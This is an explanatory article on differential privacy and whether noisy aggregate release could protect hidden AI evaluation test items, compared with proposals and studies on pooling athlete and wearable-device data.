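# Differential privacy for AI evaluation results: does the case of pooled athlete data carry over?

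## The basics of differential privacy and of AI evaluation results

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing statistics about confidential records. A procedure that meets it adds enough random noise to its results that the published figure would have been nearly as likely if any one record had been different. The US Census Bureau and several large technology companies have used it to release totals about people without exposing individuals.

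An AI evaluation also produces totals. The evaluator (a government institute, a company, a research group) gives a model hundreds of questions or tasks and publishes the share that it answered correctly or refused. Evaluators often keep the prompts and transcripts (records of what the model did with each prompt) confidential, because some contain dangerous information and because a test loses its value once developers train models on its questions. Could evaluators publish useful totals while hiding every prompt and transcript? Stenger (2024), in *Information Flows for Athletes' Health and Performance Data*, suggested differential privacy for a comparable problem in sport, where teams hold records that would help research on injuries but do not want to share them with competitors.

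### The definition

Exact statistics can reveal a single record. Freiberger (2024), in *Differential privacy*, gives the example of a database of incomes. Anyone who can get the average over all rows and the average over all rows but one can work out the income in the missing row. Forbidding that pair of questions does not help much, because many other combinations of statistics reveal the same information and nobody can check them all.

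Dwork and Roth (2014) show in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that this weakness affects every useful procedure without randomness. Such a procedure gives different answers on at least two datasets. If one is turned into the other a row at a time, the answer must change at some step. An observer who already knows all the other rows can then tell from the answer whether the row changed at that step has its old or new value.

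In *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), Dwork, McSherry and colleagues proposed the definition that the field still builds on, which they called ε-indistinguishability. It starts from *neighbouring datasets*, which are two datasets that differ in one record. In the 2006 paper, one entry has a different value; Dwork and Roth instead add or remove a record, which changes a few constants but not the idea. Choosing the *unit of privacy*, or what counts as one record (a test item, a transcript, an athlete, a team), is a separate decision.

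A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and y and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

Under this inequality, the chance of any given outcome with one dataset is at most e^ε times its chance with the neighbouring dataset, plus δ. The limit holds in both directions because x and y can swap places. The probabilities come only from the procedure's own random draws. The inequality does not depend on what the observer already knows or may later find out. This is the main advantage over removing names from a file, where one outside source can undo the protection. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy, or ε-differential privacy.

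The condition is strict because it must hold for every set of possible outputs, as an old survey technique shows. To ask about illegal behaviour, a researcher tells each respondent to flip a coin in private. On tails, the respondent answers truthfully. On heads, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Somebody who has done the illegal thing says "yes" with probability 3/4, and somebody who has not says it with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so Dwork and Roth give the technique an ε of ln 3, about 1.1. Freiberger describes a simpler version in which heads always means "yes". That version protects the people who say "yes", but nobody who has done the illegal thing says "no". A "no" therefore reveals that the respondent has not done it, and no value of ε satisfies the inequality with δ = 0.

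To see what a given ε means in practice, imagine an observer who reads the published output and has to guess whether it came from x or from y. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, restate the definition as a limit on that observer's two error rates, the false positives (P_FP) and the false negatives (P_FN):

P_FP + e^ε · P_FN ≥ 1 − δ  and  e^ε · P_FP + P_FN ≥ 1 − δ

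If ε is small, the observer cannot make both error rates small. With δ = 0, these inequalities and the definition give the following limits.

| ε | e^ε | Highest belief the observer can reach, starting from 50% | Highest detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 14% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 99.4% |

At ε = 0.1, the observer's belief barely changes. At ε = 1, she may have reason to be suspicious but not enough to draw a conclusion. At ε = 5, the guarantee no longer prevents her from becoming nearly certain.

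These are upper limits, and a particular release may reveal less. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) expresses the same limit as a lower bound on the observer's errors and plots how the errors trade off under different noise distributions. Dwork and Roth note that a procedure that fails to meet even ε = 15 may leak something trivial or the whole database, and that we cannot tell which from ε alone.

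There is no agreed value of ε. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). Gary Howarth, a co-author, said, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness." In the December 2023 draft, Near and Darais (2023) described ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. They added that many real deployments had used values between 1 and 20, and that experiments had found little meaningful privacy in some cases toward the top of that range. NIST presented the final text as a clearer version of the draft.

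The second number, δ, allows for rare outputs at which the ratio exceeds the limit set by ε. It has to be very small. Suppose, for example, that an evaluator with a hidden test of 100 items picks one at random and publishes it word for word. Changing any one item affects the output only if that item is picked, which happens one time in 100. The procedure therefore satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, yet every run exposes an item in full. Dwork and colleagues used a procedure of this kind to argue against looser definitions. Dwork and Roth call values of δ around one over the number of records "very dangerous" and ask for values far smaller.

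Differential privacy limits what a release reveals through any one record, but by design it does not limit what people learn from the findings, even when ε is tiny. For example, if a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premium. In Dwork and Roth's account, this does not breach the smoker's privacy, because the study would have reached the same finding without his record.

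### Sensitivity and noise

How much noise a statistic needs depends on how far one record can move it. The *sensitivity* of a statistic f is the largest such movement over all pairs of neighbouring datasets:

Δf = max ‖f(x) − f(y)‖₁

where the double bars mean the sum of the absolute changes, in case f consists of several numbers. A count of correct answers has sensitivity 1. An accuracy score over n items, with n fixed and public, has sensitivity 1/n. If the evaluator publishes three tallies (correct, wrong, refused) and one item moves from "correct" to "refused", one tally falls by 1 and another rises by 1, so the sensitivity is 2. It is 1 under Dwork and Roth's convention, because adding or removing an item touches a single tally. Where m tallies overlap, so that one item can count in all of them, the sensitivity may be as high as m.

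Sensitivity depends only on the statistic, not on the data. Dwork and colleagues describe ε as a parameter that has to be set as a matter of policy.

The *Laplace mechanism* computes the true value and adds a random draw from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially. The curve has scale b = Δf/ε, and its density at t is (1/2b)·exp(−|t|/b). This gives pure ε-differential privacy. When f returns a single number, the density at any output z with dataset x is proportional to exp(−ε|f(x) − z|/Δf), and the density with dataset y is the same expression with f(y) in place of f(x). The two exponents differ by at most ε|f(x) − f(y)|/Δf. Since |f(x) − f(y)| is never more than Δf, this difference is at most ε, so the ratio of the densities is at most e^ε.

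For example, suppose a model got 83 of 100 test items right. The evaluator chooses ε = 1, draws noise of, say, +1.3 from a Laplace distribution of scale 1, and publishes 84.3. An observer who already knows the results on 99 of the items, 82 of them correct, wants to know the last one. If the model got it right, the true count is 83 and the density at 84.3 is ½e^(−1.3), about 0.136. If the model got it wrong, the true count is 82 and the density is ½e^(−2.3), about 0.050. The ratio is e^1, about 2.72, which is the maximum that the guarantee allows. If the observer started at even odds, she now gives a 73% probability that the model got the item right. Outputs below 82 would have been equally strong evidence that the model got it wrong, and outputs between 82 and 83 would have given her less information. Over many repetitions, her best guess would be correct about 70% of the time.

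With this protection, the published count is off by 1 question on average and by less than 3 questions in 95% of draws. At ε = 0.1, it is off by 10 questions on average and by less than 30 questions in 95% of draws, which makes the result useless on a test of this length. At ε = 5, the average error is 0.2 of a question. If the evaluator then rounded to the nearest whole number, she would publish the exact count about 92% of the time, and the observer who has the other 99 results could usually work out the last one.

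The *Gaussian mechanism* draws the noise from a normal distribution instead. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give its variance as

σ² = 2 ln(1.25/δ) · (Δ₂f)² / ε²

Here Δ₂f is the sensitivity in Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes), and the result is an (ε, δ) guarantee with δ above zero. The standard proof of the formula covers values of ε below 1. For a single count, the Gaussian mechanism adds more noise than the Laplace mechanism. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 9.7 questions, against 2.8 for Laplace noise at the same ε. The Gaussian mechanism can add less noise when the evaluator publishes many statistics at once. If one item can change each of 100 overlapping tallies by 1, the sensitivity is 100 for the Laplace mechanism but only 10, the square root of 100, for the Gaussian. The standard deviation on each tally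 is then about 97 for Gaussian noise and 283 for Laplace. Near and Darais therefore saw no need for the weaker (ε, δ) form when only a few statistics are involved.

Both mechanisms are simple to describe but easy to implement incorrectly. The proofs assume exact real numbers, while computers store rounded ones. As a result, a textbook implementation may produce some outputs with one dataset that it could never produce with its neighbour. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal report that an attacker can exploit these differences with just a few queries. Near and Darais compared implementing the mechanisms to programming cryptography and advised people to use existing libraries.

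Once a noisy figure is published, nothing that anyone does to it can weaken the privacy guarantee. People can round 84.3 to 84, turn it into a percentage, rank it against another model's score or feed it to an AI system along with everything else they know. Dwork and Roth prove this *post-processing* property as follows. If g is any later calculation and S is any set of possible results, then g's result falls in S exactly when the noisy output falls in T, the set of values that g sends into S. The original inequality holds for T, so it holds for S with the same ε and δ. If g involves random choices, it amounts to a random pick among fixed calculations, each of which satisfies the inequality.

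The argument holds only if g uses the published output and not the confidential records. An evaluator who goes back to the transcripts to explain a surprising score or pick out a typical failure is making a new release. That release needs its own noise, and its ε adds to the first release's ε.

### From test item to aggregate result

An evaluation begins with a *test item*, which is a prompt or task together with an answer key or scoring rule. Terms vary, and in a January 2026 engineering article, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the item a "task", each attempt at it a "trial", and the scoring logic a "grader". Evaluators often run several trials of the same item because a model's outputs vary from run to run.

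In one kind of test item, the model must find and repair a fault in a computer program. It reads files, runs commands, and tries another change when one fails. The *transcript* is the complete record of this run, including the tool calls, the intermediate results and any reasoning the model wrote out. It may fill many pages, and it normally contains the prompt, so publishing the transcript also publishes the test item. After the run, the grader checks whether the repaired program passes a set of tests and returns a 1 or a 0. Other items need an answer key, a second language model as judge, or a person with a scoring guide. The evaluator adds up the scores and reports an *aggregate result*, such as 83 correct out of 100.

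An evaluation reduces many pages of transcript to a single 1 or 0, and 100 of those scores to one total. Differential privacy adds noise to this total, which requires a known limit on how far any one item can move it. With scores of 0 or 1, that limit is 1. If a judge model awards between 0 and 10 points, one item can shift the total by 10, so the noise has to be ten times as large. Similarly, if the evaluation runs each item five times and counts every success, one item can shift the count by 5. Averaging the five attempts first brings the limit back to 1.

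The noise protects against people who read the published figure, but the evaluator still holds all the items and transcripts. Near and Darais warned that a breach of the stored data would cancel the guarantee.

### What evaluators should disclose

A score published on its own is of little use, however well that protects the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?* is the fullest official statement of what should accompany a score. The Canadian AI Safety Institute published this guidance in 2026 through Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a government department. It is part of a series by members of the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which links government evaluators in several countries. The EU AI Office and institutes in France and Singapore contributed other parts.

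ISED's starting point is to maximise transparency. At a minimum, it wants evaluators to report the test's purpose and context of use, the method, the model tested and its settings, the uncertainty and limitations of the results, and whether they have a conflict of interest. The method includes the instructions to a judge model, the scoring guide for human graders and how far people checked the automated scores. The settings include the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question.

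To illustrate uncertainty, ISED uses the same figures as the noisy count example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Another 100 similar questions would have given a somewhat different score, and the 95% confidence interval that allows for this runs from 74% to 89%. A second model with 87 correct may therefore be no better. Laplace noise at ε = 1 would add further error, usually under 3 questions. The evaluator can publish the scale of that noise because the protection depends only on keeping the actual draw secret. Readers can then widen the interval to allow for both sources of error, so a noisy release can still meet the demand for honest error bars.

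The guidance names three kinds of material to withhold:

- **Hazardous content.** Tests of knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or about cyberattacks, may contain detailed questions and answers on how to carry them out. ISED advises evaluators to describe how they built and validated such a dataset, perhaps with synthetic examples, and to show the contents only to vetted recipients who need them.
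- **Adversarial methods.** A full report on how testers got around a model's safeguards would serve as a manual for doing it again. Evaluators should keep back whatever parts of the metrics, the protocol and the test set would help an attacker.
- **Test sets at risk of contamination.** Published items find their way into training data, and later models then score well on questions they have already seen. Evaluators can plant marker strings in published data to help detect this, but ISED thinks it generally difficult to keep anything public out of training sets. It proposes holding back part of every benchmark, both as a check on the published part and as at least one clean measurement.

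ISED does not mention differential privacy, but for adversarial testing it calls for "careful analysis of what could be inferred from the shared information". For a noisy total, ε gives part of that analysis as a number. It does not cover the other disclosures ISED calls for, such as a description of the dataset, a judge's instructions and a sample question. Somebody wrote each of these texts with the hidden items in view, and adding noise to the score does not make them any less revealing.

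How much to share also depends on who receives it. ISED distinguishes between the public, trusted actors such as governments and designated evaluation networks, and the system's developers or owners. The public should get enough to understand the result with little risk of misuse. Trusted actors can receive more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need the detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to fix them. Noisy totals suit the public release best, because a developer cannot fix a fault using only a refusal rate and needs the transcript in which the safeguard failed.

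The rule on contamination is also aimed mainly at developers. ISED warns that developers can use released test items to generate more synthetic training data, so evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test set to reduce the risk substantially. It reports that third-party evaluators are still debating the right amount.

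## Pooled athlete data as proposed and as tried

Sports scientists want to pool data because a single squad has too few athletes to answer many of their questions. In one project, researchers could replicate fewer than 30% of the applied sports science studies they examined. In another analysis, the average study's estimated chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect was as low as 11%. In *Unifying to Advance Understanding*, Warmenhoven, Shrier and colleagues (2026) cite both findings to argue for larger collaborations.

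In December 2024, Stenger and Yuanyuan Feng, a colleague at the University of Vermont, wrote a proposal that describes a hypothetical scenario. It contains no athlete data, experiment or deployment, and names no team that has agreed to take part. The closest real release came from the same university and covered students who wore sleep-tracking rings.

### Four flows of athlete data

Teams now record players' movements, heart rates, sleep and diet. Stenger's paper describes two existing flows of this data and two that differential privacy might make possible.

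| Flow | Who receives the data | What it is for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team-centred | The head coach, then assistants, medical and administrative staff; athletes mostly at the coach's discretion | Competitive advantage and athletes' development | Exists |
| Athlete-centred | The athlete, sometimes with a personal coach | The athlete's own training | Exists |
| Research-centred | Researchers in health, social science and technology | Questions such as how to reduce injuries | Proposed |
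| Community-centred | People with a common interest, such as the teams in a league | Decisions that affect all of them | Proposed |

Most data follows the team-centred route, and athletes have little control over it. They can usually refuse to take part but often choose not to, because team sports reward personal sacrifice. Some coaches have used tracking data to expose a player's lack of effort without the player's permission. According to Stenger, injured or overworked athletes rarely answer questions about health or exertion truthfully, because they could lose their place in the team. A pooled dataset would contain these false answers. Differential privacy would not lead athletes to answer more honestly, because the coach would still see their original replies.

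Teams mostly avoid sharing data with competitors unless their league requires it. The paper calls these cases "information no-flows" and adds that the norms behind them block sharing regardless of privacy. This is a problem for the proposal, because adding noise may reassure a club that fears exposing a player's injury but would not persuade one that refuses because clubs do not help each other.

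The research-centred flow therefore depends on two assumptions that Stenger states: that differential privacy can conceal athletes' identities, and that concealing them also preserves the teams' competitive advantage. The second does not follow from the first, because a team's averages may reveal its training methods. The community-centred flow is less developed. The paper gives the example of a league that wants to build a shared facility and needs every team to agree, but does not specify which statistics the teams would exchange.

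### Unusual bodies

Stenger also raises a serious objection to the idea. Athletes often reach the top because of unusual physical characteristics, which can make them recognisable in biometric and movement data. Differential privacy may be unable to hide these characteristics while keeping the data useful.

Allowing for outliers makes a differentially private average noisier. Suppose a league publishes the mean height of 25 players and allows for any height from 170 to 230 cm. Replacing one player can move the mean by up to 60/25 = 2.4 cm, so Laplace noise at ε = 1 puts the published figure off by 2.4 cm on average. Lowering the upper limit to 210 cm would cut the average error from noise to 1.6 cm, but the league would then have to count every taller player as 210 cm.

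Pooling greatly reduces the average error, to 0.024 cm with 2,500 players and the original range. But injury researchers want to know how stride, joint load, sleep and training combine in the weeks before an injury, not just the players' mean height. An unusual athlete may stand out in all of these at once. Preserving more of these details in a release requires more noise for the same ε.

### Contextual integrity

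The proposal's vocabulary comes from *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. The theory defines privacy as information flowing in ways that suit the social setting, rather than as secrecy or individual control over information. A rule for a flow has five parts: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it may pass, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

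In a medical example from *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Benthall and Cummings, 2024), a patient's record may go from a family doctor to a specialist when the patient asks for a referral, but it should not go to the patient's employer. Contextual integrity also treats a blocked flow of information as a possible failure of privacy, for instance when patients cannot tell their doctors about their health. In sport, who should hear about an athlete's sore knee can depend on whether the physiotherapist works for the athlete or for the team.

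The five parts were not enough to describe a noisy statistic, because they assume that a complete piece of information about one person either passes or does not. A differentially private average concerns many people and passes with noise added. Benthall and Cummings therefore added a sixth part, the *transmission property*, which describes what a technique does to the information in transit. For example, "with Gaussian noise of variance 1" is a transmission property, whereas "with the subject's consent" is a transmission principle.

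They tested the addition on the US census figures that states use to redraw electoral districts. Before 2020, the Census Bureau protected these figures by swapping people or their characteristics between records. For the 2020 census, it switched to differential privacy. The sender, recipients, subjects, information and legal conditions were the same under both methods, so the original theory could not be used to distinguish the methods, although the census dispute was about this change.

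Saying that data are protected by differential privacy is not enough either, because the protection depends on ε. At ε = 0 the census figures would be useless for drawing districts, and with no limit on ε they would have no protection. Benthall and Cummings want a description to state ε and δ, the algorithm, who adds the noise, and whether the stated values cover all releases from the data. They do not settle which values suit which setting. They also concede that society has few settled expectations about differential privacy, partly because many people do not understand it.

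Stenger wants to use the sixth part as a form of disclosure, so that teams know what they are agreeing to and researchers know where the data has lost accuracy. But the paper does not fill it in for athletes. It proposes no value of ε or δ, no algorithm and no list of statistics, and it does not work out what protecting one person's data would require when teams measure their athletes every day.

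### The LEMURS study

The Lived Experiences Measured Using Rings Study, or LEMURS, began at the University of Vermont in autumn 2022. About 600 first-year students wore Oura rings, which record sleep, heart rate and body temperature, and answered weekly surveys about stress, anxiety and daily life. The researchers replaced names with code numbers but still worried that combinations of answers could identify people, especially transgender students and students of colour.

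Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025) first showed in *Aim High, Stay Private* that this worry was justified. They took two files from the study, a survey file with 108 columns and a ring file with 19, and played an attacker who has the survey file and wants to find the same people in the ring file. The attacker looked for rows with the same week and stress score, compared the sleep that students reported with the sleep that their rings measured, and found four matching rows. A difference of up to half an hour counted as a perfect match, and larger differences scored progressively less.

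This attacker had unusually detailed information, since few outsiders know a student's exact score on a stress questionnaire in a given week. For professional athletes, some of the equivalent information is public because newspapers report who was injured and when.

The team, which included Joseph Near, the NIST guidelines' lead author, then produced artificial versions of both files under differential privacy. In 2026 a medical informatics journal published a revised version of the work, *Aim high, stay private*, by Ghasemizade, Lovato and colleagues, with repeated runs and some important corrections.

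### How AIM makes synthetic records

A *synthetic dataset* has the same columns as the original but consists of invented rows. Researchers can load it into their usual software and run analyses that nobody had planned. The LEMURS team made theirs with AIM, the Adaptive and Iterative Mechanism, which McKenna, Mullins and colleagues developed at the University of Massachusetts (*AIM*, 2022).

AIM works with tables of counts called *marginals*. A marginal for sleep and stress, for example, shows how many rows combine six hours of sleep with a stress score of 20, how many combine seven hours with a score of 15, and so on. The procedure runs as follows:

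1. The user lists the marginals that matter most. In the LEMURS work these were pairs of columns.
2. AIM spends a small part of the privacy budget on noisy counts for each column by itself, a step that *PRISMA* (2026), a paper on car data, describes as an improvement on starting from a uniform guess.
3. From these counts it estimates how the values in the whole dataset are distributed.
4. It looks for a marginal that this estimate gets badly wrong and that is worth the cost of measuring.
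5. It counts the real rows in that marginal and adds Gaussian noise to every cell.
6. It fits a new estimate that agrees as closely as possible with all the noisy counts so far.
7. It repeats steps 4 to 6 until it reaches its limit, then draws synthetic rows from the final estimate.

Step 4 needs protection of its own, because the choice of marginal depends on the real data and could reveal something about it. AIM gives each candidate marginal r a score and picks one at random, with higher scores more likely to win. In the earlier method that AIM extends, the score is

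q_r = ‖M_r(D) − M_r(p̂)‖₁ − n_r

where M_r(D) is the real table, M_r(p̂) is the table that the current estimate predicts, and n_r is the number of cells. The first term measures how wrong the estimate is. The second counts against large tables, which collect noise in every cell. The chance of choosing r is proportional to exp(ε·q_r/2Δ), where ε here is the share of the budget for this one choice and Δ is the sensitivity of the scores. AIM's own score also takes into account how relevant the marginal is to the user's list and how much budget remains.

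In step 5, AIM can measure a whole marginal with the same privacy budget as a single cell, because each row falls in exactly one cell of the marginal. Steps 6 and 7 use only the noisy counts, so by the post-processing property they use no additional privacy budget. The procedure stops when the budget runs out. According to *Bounding the Excess Risk for Linear Models* (2024), it also keeps the fitted model within a set size.

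In McKenna and colleagues' own tests, AIM's error was lower than the next best method's by a factor of 1.6 on average. They cautioned that no synthetic dataset can be accurate for every purpose. A pattern that the chosen marginals do not capture may disappear, and users of most generators get no warning.

### What survived the noise

The LEMURS team judged the synthetic data by repeating two analyses. The first predicted students' stress from twelve survey columns and was scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The second, taken from a published study of the ring data, estimated how a student's stress changes when she sleeps more than she usually does. In the real data, the coefficient was about −0.9, meaning that each extra hour of sleep went with a stress score almost one point lower.

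The 2025 paper reports one synthetic dataset for each value of ε. The 2026 version gives the mean and standard deviation over ten.

| ε | R², 2025 | R², 2026 | Sleep coefficient, 2025 | Sleep coefficient, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.710 | 0.71 | −0.897 | −0.89 |
| 1 | 0.386 | 0.32 ± 0.15 | +0.130 | −0.01 ± 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.606 | 0.58 ± 0.05 | −0.028 | −0.11 ± 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.64 ± 0.02 | −0.316 | −0.33 ± 0.25 |
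| 10 | 0.693 | 0.68 ± 0.02 | −0.214 | −0.56 ± 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.641 | 0.68 ± 0.02 | −0.944 | −0.59 ± 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.733 | 0.72 ± 0.02 | −0.679 | −0.60 ± 0.17 |

Both versions recommend ε = 5 as a good balance for this dataset. That choice works well for predicting stress, where R² keeps about 90% of its original value. But the sleep finding shrinks on average to little more than a third of its original size, and it varies widely from run to run. If the runs follow a normal curve, roughly one synthetic dataset in ten at ε = 5 would show the opposite relationship, with more sleep going with more stress. A researcher who downloads only one synthetic dataset cannot tell whether the relationship in it has been reversed.

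In the 2025 paper, the sign of the coefficient flipped at ε = 1. The ten runs in the later version suggest that this was chance. The average effect is practically zero, so the finding is lost at this setting, and a single dataset is about as likely to show a positive coefficient as a negative one.

Adding less noise does not fully restore the coefficient. Even at ε = 100, where the formal protection is negligible, it reaches only two thirds of its real value. Ghasemizade and colleagues attribute the error that remains above ε = 5 to the limits of the generators. Here, that is probably partly because the analysis compares each student's weeks with her own average, which links many rows of the file, while AIM was fitting pairs of columns. Researchers who study athletes often ask the same kind of question, such as whether a player gets injured after training harder than usual.

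AIM works on numbers and coded categories, so the researchers also had to remove the columns in which students had written answers in their own words.

### A guarantee for a week, not a student

In the LEMURS files, each row is one student's entry for one week, so a student who stays in the study contributes many rows. AIM protected each row separately. The journal version says this in its limitations section (where it once calls the entries "daily") and adds that the method does not formally protect a participant's whole contribution. But its summary for general readers says that "any individual's contribution becomes indistinguishable".

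The bound of ε = 5 covers a single weekly entry. If a student handed in ten entries, the standard bound for all ten together is at least ten times as high, or ε ≥ 50, which rules out almost nothing. Even ε = 5 is too high to keep an attacker from near certainty, as the earlier table of limits showed.

The team also tried to attack the synthetic data directly with a form of *membership inference*, which means working out from a release whether a given record was in the data. The attack relies on the idea that some synthetic row will tend to lie closer to a student's record if that record was in the original file. The attacker measures the distance from the target record to the nearest synthetic row and guesses "in" when the distance is small.

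In the 2025 paper, Ghasemizade and colleagues ran this attack at ε = 10 on eight records, which were the four matches from the linkage attack as they appeared in each of the two files. The attacker did about as well as random guessing, with a slight advantage on one record. The team inferred that ε = 5 would be safer still. For the journal version, they repeated the test at ε = 5 on ten randomly chosen records from each file, and the results were again close to chance.

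These tests are weak evidence of safety because they cover a handful of records and one kind of attack. To save computing time, the researchers also fitted AIM once to each full file and drew all the synthetic datasets from that fit. The attack is supposed to learn by comparing releases made with the target's record to releases made without it, but it is unclear where the releases without the record came from if every draw used the full file.

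A smaller problem is how the team chose ε = 5. They compared synthetic files with the real one at seven settings, and Ghasemizade and colleagues acknowledge that tuning ε this way can itself leak information.

LEMURS also had an easier task than the athlete proposal would. One university held all the data, so no rivals had to agree to share. It had about 600 participants, who were not selected for unusual bodies, whereas a football squad has a few dozen players. LEMURS shows that a research group can build and publish differentially private files from wearable-device data, but not that competing teams would contribute their data.

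### Synthetic athletes without a guarantee

Sports scientists have produced synthetic versions of real athlete data, but with methods that don't provide an ε. Naughton, Weaving and colleagues built a free web application to do this, described in *Synthetic Data as a Strategy to Resolve Data Privacy and Confidentiality Concerns* (2023). It runs on synthpop, a software package that creates a new dataset one column at a time, using decision trees to predict each column from the earlier ones. They tried it on data from 28 academy rugby league players in pre-season and from 22 team-sport players before and after six days of hard interval training.

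The synthetic averages did not differ significantly from the real ones, and the overall distributions were similar. Naughton and colleagues concluded that teams could share such files freely. But these tests measure only how well a synthetic file resembles the original, so an exact copy would pass all of them. The researchers themselves mention that a world-record holder could remain identifiable if someone linked the synthetic file to another dataset containing the record performance.

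Warmenhoven, Impellizzeri and colleagues (2025) later looked more closely at what can go wrong in *Synthetic Data for Sharing and Exploration in High‑Performance Sport*, using three seasons of data from 34 professional footballers at one club. The original research had linked injuries to a player's training load in the current week relative to recent weeks. The team set up synthpop in seven ways and generated 500 synthetic datasets with each setup but one.

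The simplest set-up came closest to reproducing the injury result, but it lost the pattern of each player's training over time. The original injury estimate was 0.90 on the log-odds scale, and the synthetic estimates differed from the original by 0.37 on average. When the researchers added the loads of the three previous weeks as predictors, the average error in weekly load fell from 463 units to 295, but the error in the injury estimate doubled to 0.75. A file that suits one research question may therefore give misleading results for another. The LEMURS files similarly preserved the stress predictions better than the sleep effect.

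The injuries posed the main privacy risk. In the first four set-ups the team kept the real injury weeks, although the public often knows when a footballer was hurt and could use the date to identify him. Generating artificial injuries from the players' training records took more than 22 minutes per dataset, so the team did not try to generate 500. The workable alternatives were to place injuries at random or to stop using the player's identity as a predictor, and both lost some of what makes the data interesting.

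Publishing many synthetic datasets lets other researchers see how much the results vary, but Warmenhoven and colleagues warn that people can compare the copies to improve their guesses about the real values. Without a formal guarantee, nobody can say how much each copy adds to the risk. Under differential privacy, extra copies drawn from one fitted model add nothing to the stated privacy loss, and each new fit to the real data adds a known amount.

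The 2025 paper mentions differential privacy only once, citing evidence that it was of limited use for data with repeated measurements of the same people. Most athlete monitoring produces data of this kind. The researchers published example synthetic datasets from two of their set-ups, which are based on real professional athletes but have no formal privacy guarantee.

### Pooling by rules and contracts

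Leagues already pool athlete data without any of these techniques. The Pac-12, an American college sports conference, ran a Health Analytics Program that collected data across men's and women's sports for research. The National Football League works with Amazon to collect data on players' running speeds and tackle impacts, which it uses to improve its safety requirements for equipment. Stenger cites both as cases where an organisation above the teams took charge. Differential privacy can only make teams less reluctant to contribute data, whereas such an organisation can require them to do so.

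Contracts limit what the organisation may do with the data. *Athlete data sovereignty* (Kwon, 2025) describes the National Football League's 2020 agreement with its players' union, which requires consent, restricts secondary uses and sets up joint oversight. The National Basketball Association's 2023 agreement gives players access to their data and prohibits commercial use without fresh approval. Kwon also argues that consent in elite sport is often a formality, because athletes who refuse may risk their jobs. In many places the law does not settle who owns the data. A small ε would not settle this either, since a team could publish well-protected statistics that its players never agreed to release.

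Warmenhoven and colleagues (2026) discuss three arrangements for research across several organisations. In a gated warehouse, a committee reviews each request before researchers can use the data. In a *federated analysis*, the data stays with each team, the researchers send their code to it, and only summary results come back. The third is synthetic data. The paper does not discuss differential privacy, which could strengthen the federated arrangement. Exact summaries from a squad of 30 can expose a single player in the same way that two exact averages expose one person's income.

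Federated analysis has worked on a large scale outside sport. A European project on obesity linked eight groups of participants in six countries without moving anyone's individual records. The project's members first had to agree on common definitions for 96 variables. Sports teams would have to do the same with or without added noise, because a pooled injury rate means little if one club counts every missed training session and another counts only missed matches.

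The authors do not expect any of these arrangements to overcome secrecy by itself. They warn that teams may see even synthetic copies or summary results as a threat to their competitive advantage, since both contain information about their players. They suggest negotiating data-sharing agreements with the teams and involving athletes' associations in the projects.

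## What counts as one record, and which secrets are covered

A value of ε means little until the publisher says what counts as one record (the unit of privacy). In the LEMURS data, for example, ε = 5 covered only a student's entry for one week. NIST wrote in its December 2023 draft guidelines that the unit of privacy is in many ways more important than ε for people's actual privacy.

The draft explains why with an invented coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. Someone who knows what everyone else bought wants to know whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. If one record is a single sale, the noise only has to hide one latte, so the published total reveals the answer. The guarantee protects the answer if one record is everything a customer bought.

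NIST advises writing down each possible harm as a pair of situations that an attacker would like to tell apart. The guarantee applies if the two situations differ by one unit, but it may offer little protection if they differ by more.

### Candidate units in sport and in AI evaluation

| One record is... | With a small ε, the release hides... | It may still reveal... |
|---|---|---|
| A measurement | One night's sleep or one training session | An injury that shows up over several weeks |
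| An athlete | Everything one player contributed | How the player's team trains |
| A team | Everything one squad contributed | Patterns across the league |
| A transcript | One run of the model | A prompt that appears in other transcripts |
| A test item | The prompt, the answer key and all runs | Content that reworded versions share |
| A family of reworded items | All versions of one question | The subject that an expert's questions have in common |
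| An expert | Every question that one person wrote | What the model can do across the whole test |

Small units need less noise, but they don't hide patterns that span many units. In NIST's example of electricity meters, a guarantee for single readings hides one reading but not the steady heavy use of a household that mines bitcoin. Athlete data has the same weakness, since a sore knee changes many days of running data. Limiting how much each person contributes per day doesn't solve this, because it doesn't protect anything that happens every day.

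Küchler, Viand and colleagues (2025) warn in *DPolicy* that a narrow unit can produce an attractive ε and a false sense of privacy. They cite an analysis which found that wrong assumptions about the unit had this effect for a Google location dataset. They also describe organisations that publish every month and protect only one month of a person's data at a time. These organisations implicitly assume that outsiders will find it hard to link the monthly releases. A league that published monthly injury figures this way would make the same assumption about players who stay in one squad all season.

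Stenger's proposal treats each athlete's data as one record, since its neighbouring datasets differ in one person's data. This suits the players better than it suits the clubs that would supply the data.

### Repeated runs of one item

Running each test item several times need not increase the noise if the evaluator first averages the runs of each item. With 500 items and ten runs of each, replacing one item and all ten of its transcripts moves the final score by at most 1/500.

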